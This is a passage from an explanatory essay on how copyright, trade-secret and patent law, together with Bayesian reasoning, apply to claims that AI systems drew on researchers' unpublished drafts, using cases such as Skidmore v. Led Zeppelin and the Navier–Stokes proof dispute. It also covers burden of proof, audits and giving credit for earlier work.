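If a false accusation and a missed leak are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. This is roughly the usual standard in American civil cases, preponderance of the evidence, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a missed leak, the threshold is 90%. The hypothetical case barely reaches that, and a slightly higher rate for the mistake would bring it below. An investigator might reasonably ask the company for its logs when the probability of a leak is 25%, and still refuse to accuse it publicly at 80%.

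### How copyright law tests for copying

*Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020) sets out the American test for copying. The estate of the guitarist Randy Wolfe claimed that "Stairway to Heaven" copied his song "Taurus", and the case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Independent creation is a complete defence, so the claimant has to prove that the defendant copied. Without direct evidence, the claimant can show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar in ways that point to copying. The court contrasts copying with "coincidence, independent creation, or prior common source", which are also the main innocent explanations in a dispute over AI.

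To prove copyright infringement, the claimant must show both copying and substantial similarity in the parts of the work that the law protects, which do not include ideas, concepts or common elements. An unprotected detail can help prove that copying happened, but taking that detail is not itself infringement. For example, a shared mistake or an odd choice of letters might prove that an AI system used a mathematician's draft, but the mathematician would still have no copyright claim if the system took only the key idea and expressed it in its own words.

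For decades, the Ninth Circuit applied an "inverse ratio rule", under which stronger proof of access lowered the amount of similarity required. It abandoned the rule in *Skidmore*, pointing out that complete access with no similarity should never lead to liability, and that the rule favored popular works because more people have access to them. Led Zeppelin's guitarist, Jimmy Page, admitted owning an album with "Taurus" on it but denied knowing the song. The jury found that the band had access to "Taurus" but that the songs were not similar enough in their original elements, so Led Zeppelin won.

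Under Bayes' rule, weaker similarities can make copying probable once proof of access has raised the prior. This reasoning applies only to whether copying happened, and the court still accepts access as evidence of that. It does not otherwise support the old approach, because access cannot make two songs more alike.

A defendant can also copy without knowing it. Judge Owen (1976), in *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, compared George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" with "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit by the Chiffons. Both songs repeat one short phrase four times and then repeat a second phrase. Each phrase was common, but Harrison's own expert had never come across this sequence elsewhere. Both songs also add the same grace note, a brief ornamental note, at the same place in the second phrase. Owen concluded that Harrison had infringed even though he had copied the tune subconsciously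 rather than deliberately.

A developer's sincerity therefore doesn't prove that its system worked independently. The grace note also shows why investigators should ask for early versions. It appears in the first recording of "My Sweet Lord", which Billy Preston sang, but Harrison left it out when he later recorded the song himself. Someone who had only Harrison's version would have missed one of the most telling similarities.

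### Trade secrets and patents

Trade-secret law can protect ideas. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) cover scientific information, including methods and formulas, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A researcher who pasted a draft into a chatbot without checking the training settings might have trouble showing reasonable measures. Many proofs also have no obvious economic value.

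The defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, that something was wrong with how the secret was obtained. Knowing that it arrived by accident can count, if the defendant learned this before materially changing its position. A company that receives a detailed complaint before building on an idea may therefore face greater legal risk than one that receives one afterwards.

The statute allows independent derivation and reverse engineering (working out a secret from a product). But it is no defence that someone could have found the secret this way. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* cites a 1988 case on this point and advises prosecutors to establish how the defendant actually got the secret. Similarly, a successful rerun shows only that an AI system could have reached the method independently.

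Patent law generally does not distinguish between copying an invention and making it independently, according to Merges (2014), a law professor at Berkeley, though many commentators want to change this. The Congressional Research Service describes direct infringement as strict liability, meaning that the infringer's knowledge and intent are irrelevant. Nobody can patent a theorem, but a gene-editing tool based on Anthropic's enzyme system might be patentable. If someone else held a valid patent on such a tool, proof that Anthropic found the system independently would not protect the company.

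| | Copyright | Trade secret | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must show | Copying of protected expression | Wrongful acquisition, disclosure or use of a secret | Use of the patented invention |
| Whether independent creation is a defence | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| Whether it protects an unpublished idea | No | Yes, if it is valuable and the owner guarded it | Not without a patent |

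The US Supreme Court compared the last two systems in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron*, a 1974 opinion available online from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. The court cited research on multiple discovery by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas to argue that someone else would probably soon find most secret inventions. It also noted that when an invention goes into public use, competitors learn that a solution exists and may try harder to find it themselves. The court treated this as ordinary competition. News of a rival's success can have the same effect, as with the Navier–Stokes rumor. However, a rumor that began with a breach of confidence could raise separate legal questions.

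### What "access" means for an AI system

These rules developed around people, who read or hear a limited number of works. Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that developers use for training, contains more than 300 billion pages, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A developer that trains on all of it has had access to almost anything on the public web, so proving access does little to show that its model drew on any one page. *Skidmore* had already observed that streaming services dilute the idea of access. Training once on one document among trillions of words is also very different from hearing a hit song for weeks.

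Access to an unpublished draft could mean that a company stored it, trained a model on it or let an agent read it. A likelihood calculation needs to treat these cases separately, because an agent that read the draft minutes before producing the key step of its method had a much better opportunity to use it than a model whose developer only stored the file.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that a model's users also have access, through it, to the works it trained on. A mathematician who asks a commercial model for help might therefore receive another researcher's unpublished idea and have no way to recognize it as someone else's.

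The chain can be longer when models train on other models' output. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, argue that after a few generations it becomes impractical to prove access or similarity. In principle, a claimant needs to show only a reasonable possibility of access, but they say a developer can in practice call any overlap a coincidence and demand proof that the work was in the training data.

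*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) reported that no court had ruled decisively on whether outputs that closely resemble training data are illegal copies, mainly because claimants had not produced enough examples. Courts have ruled more decisively on what a model stores. According to *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025), a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that two OpenAI models had unlawfully reproduced song lyrics by memorizing them. That case was about wording, so it offers little help in judging whether a model copied a proof idea.

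Some scholars would replace similarity with a counterfactual test. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose that an output infringes on a work if a system could not have generated it without that work in its training data:

outputs that infringe on c = g(C) minus g(C without c)

Here C is the collection of training works, c is one of them, and g(C) is everything the system can generate from C. In a simple example, the works are the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 9, and the system can generate any number between two of them. Without the 9, it could generate numbers only up to 5, so every output above 5 infringes on the 9. Outputs from 2 to 5 infringe on nothing, because the system could still generate them if any one work were removed.

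Liang and Lu prove that if extremely unusual works are rare enough, outputs eventually stop depending on any single work as the collection grows. If highly unusual works keep appearing, some outputs may always depend on one of them. An unconventional proof could well be such a work.

Their test fits this subject better than similarity does, but it checks only whether the system could have produced the output on its own. A system that would find a proof once in a million attempts without a draft, and half the time with it, passes even though the draft greatly improved its chances. A developer also passes if a second source contains the same idea. As *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* explains, "I would have copied it from somewhere else" is no defence under current copyright law. The law's position makes more sense in a dispute over what happened, because the existence of another possible source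 does not show that the system used it.

### Who should have to prove what

In an ordinary copyright case, the person who claims copying has to prove it. That is hard for researchers in these disputes, because the company has the training data, the logs and the prompts. The Supreme Court noted in *Kewanee* that even in ordinary industry, the theft of a trade secret is not easy to discover or prove.

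Mukherjee and Chang propose shifting part of the burden of proof to developers. If a court finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully, other models derived mainly from that model's output would be presumed tainted. Their developers could rebut the presumption by proving that they had an independent, lawful source or had rebuilt the model. The law professor Mark Lemley, a critic of such rules, has warned that a strict version could penalize valuable products that infringe nothing. The proposal would not help Buckmaster, Thom or Mestre at present, because it applies only after a court has ruled against an earlier model.

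The case for disclosure is strong, but companies have serious objections. Opening the logs could expose other customers' conversations. Prompts and training methods are valuable secrets, and a rival could allege a leak just to see them. This is a realistic worry in the Navier–Stokes case, where one of the two mathematicians works for a competitor. Companies also cannot prove that no trace of an idea reached their models.

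The first two objections are mostly about who sees the records. A neutral auditor bound by confidentiality could search them and report only the relevant matches. The third objection is a good reason not to demand complete proof of innocence. Popular AI treats the real test as whether a closed model can prove where its ideas came from, but people often can't prove where their own came from either. Harrison could not establish in forty pages of testimony who had first come up with the notes in his song. An AI company can do better on narrower questions, such as when it froze its training data and which pages an agent opened.

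A fair arrangement would divide the burden of proof between the researcher and the company. The researcher would first provide a dated draft, evidence that the company had it, and a specific similarity that published work doesn't explain. The company would then have to answer specific questions about dates, training and logs, and let an auditor check the answers. Accidental matches are common across a whole field, so if researchers didn't have to show a specific similarity, companies would face a search for each match.

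Such a rule would also make a refusal to be audited more informative. At present, most companies keep their records private whether or not they have leaked anything. If, for example, 95% of companies with a leak and 80% of those without one refuse an audit, a refusal raises the probability of a leak from 25% to only about 28%. If audits were routine and confidential, perhaps 60% of companies with a leak would refuse, but only 10% of those without one. A refusal would then raise the probability from 25% to 67%.

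### Credit without a leak

Researchers should credit earlier work whether or not they copied it. They cite the closest previous results so that readers can see what is new, and they are expected to add a citation if they learn of a relevant result late. A specialist can decide from the published proof, without seeing OpenAI's logs, whether OpenAI should have cited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, even if its agents never opened their papers.

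Axios summarized OpenAI's position as having no ties to the other research. Even if that is true, the company would still owe Buckmaster and Alpöge an accurate account of what they did first. That account would credit them with the forced blowup for Euler and OpenAI with the one for Navier–Stokes.

The negotiations mixed this kind of credit with authorship. According to Willison, OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write a paper about its result, but would not invite Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor. Authorship normally depends on contributing to the work, and OpenAI says neither man contributed to its proof. If they did contribute, Alpöge's employer is no reason to leave him out. If they did not, OpenAI should have credited both men for their own theorem in the text and the references, which does not require co-authorship.

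Other mathematicians have objected more generally to how AI companies handle credit. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed an open letter on September 11. They criticized AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of checking results, giving credit and passing on mathematical understanding. A company can address those objections without admitting to a leak.

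Unpublished work is harder to credit because a company cannot cite a draft it has never seen. Once the researcher posts the draft with evidence of its date, the company can add a note to its own paper describing the overlap and stating when it learned of the other work. In the enzyme case, the note could state that Mestre's group had also found the repeats, if his records confirm this, and leave open whether his drafts helped Claude.
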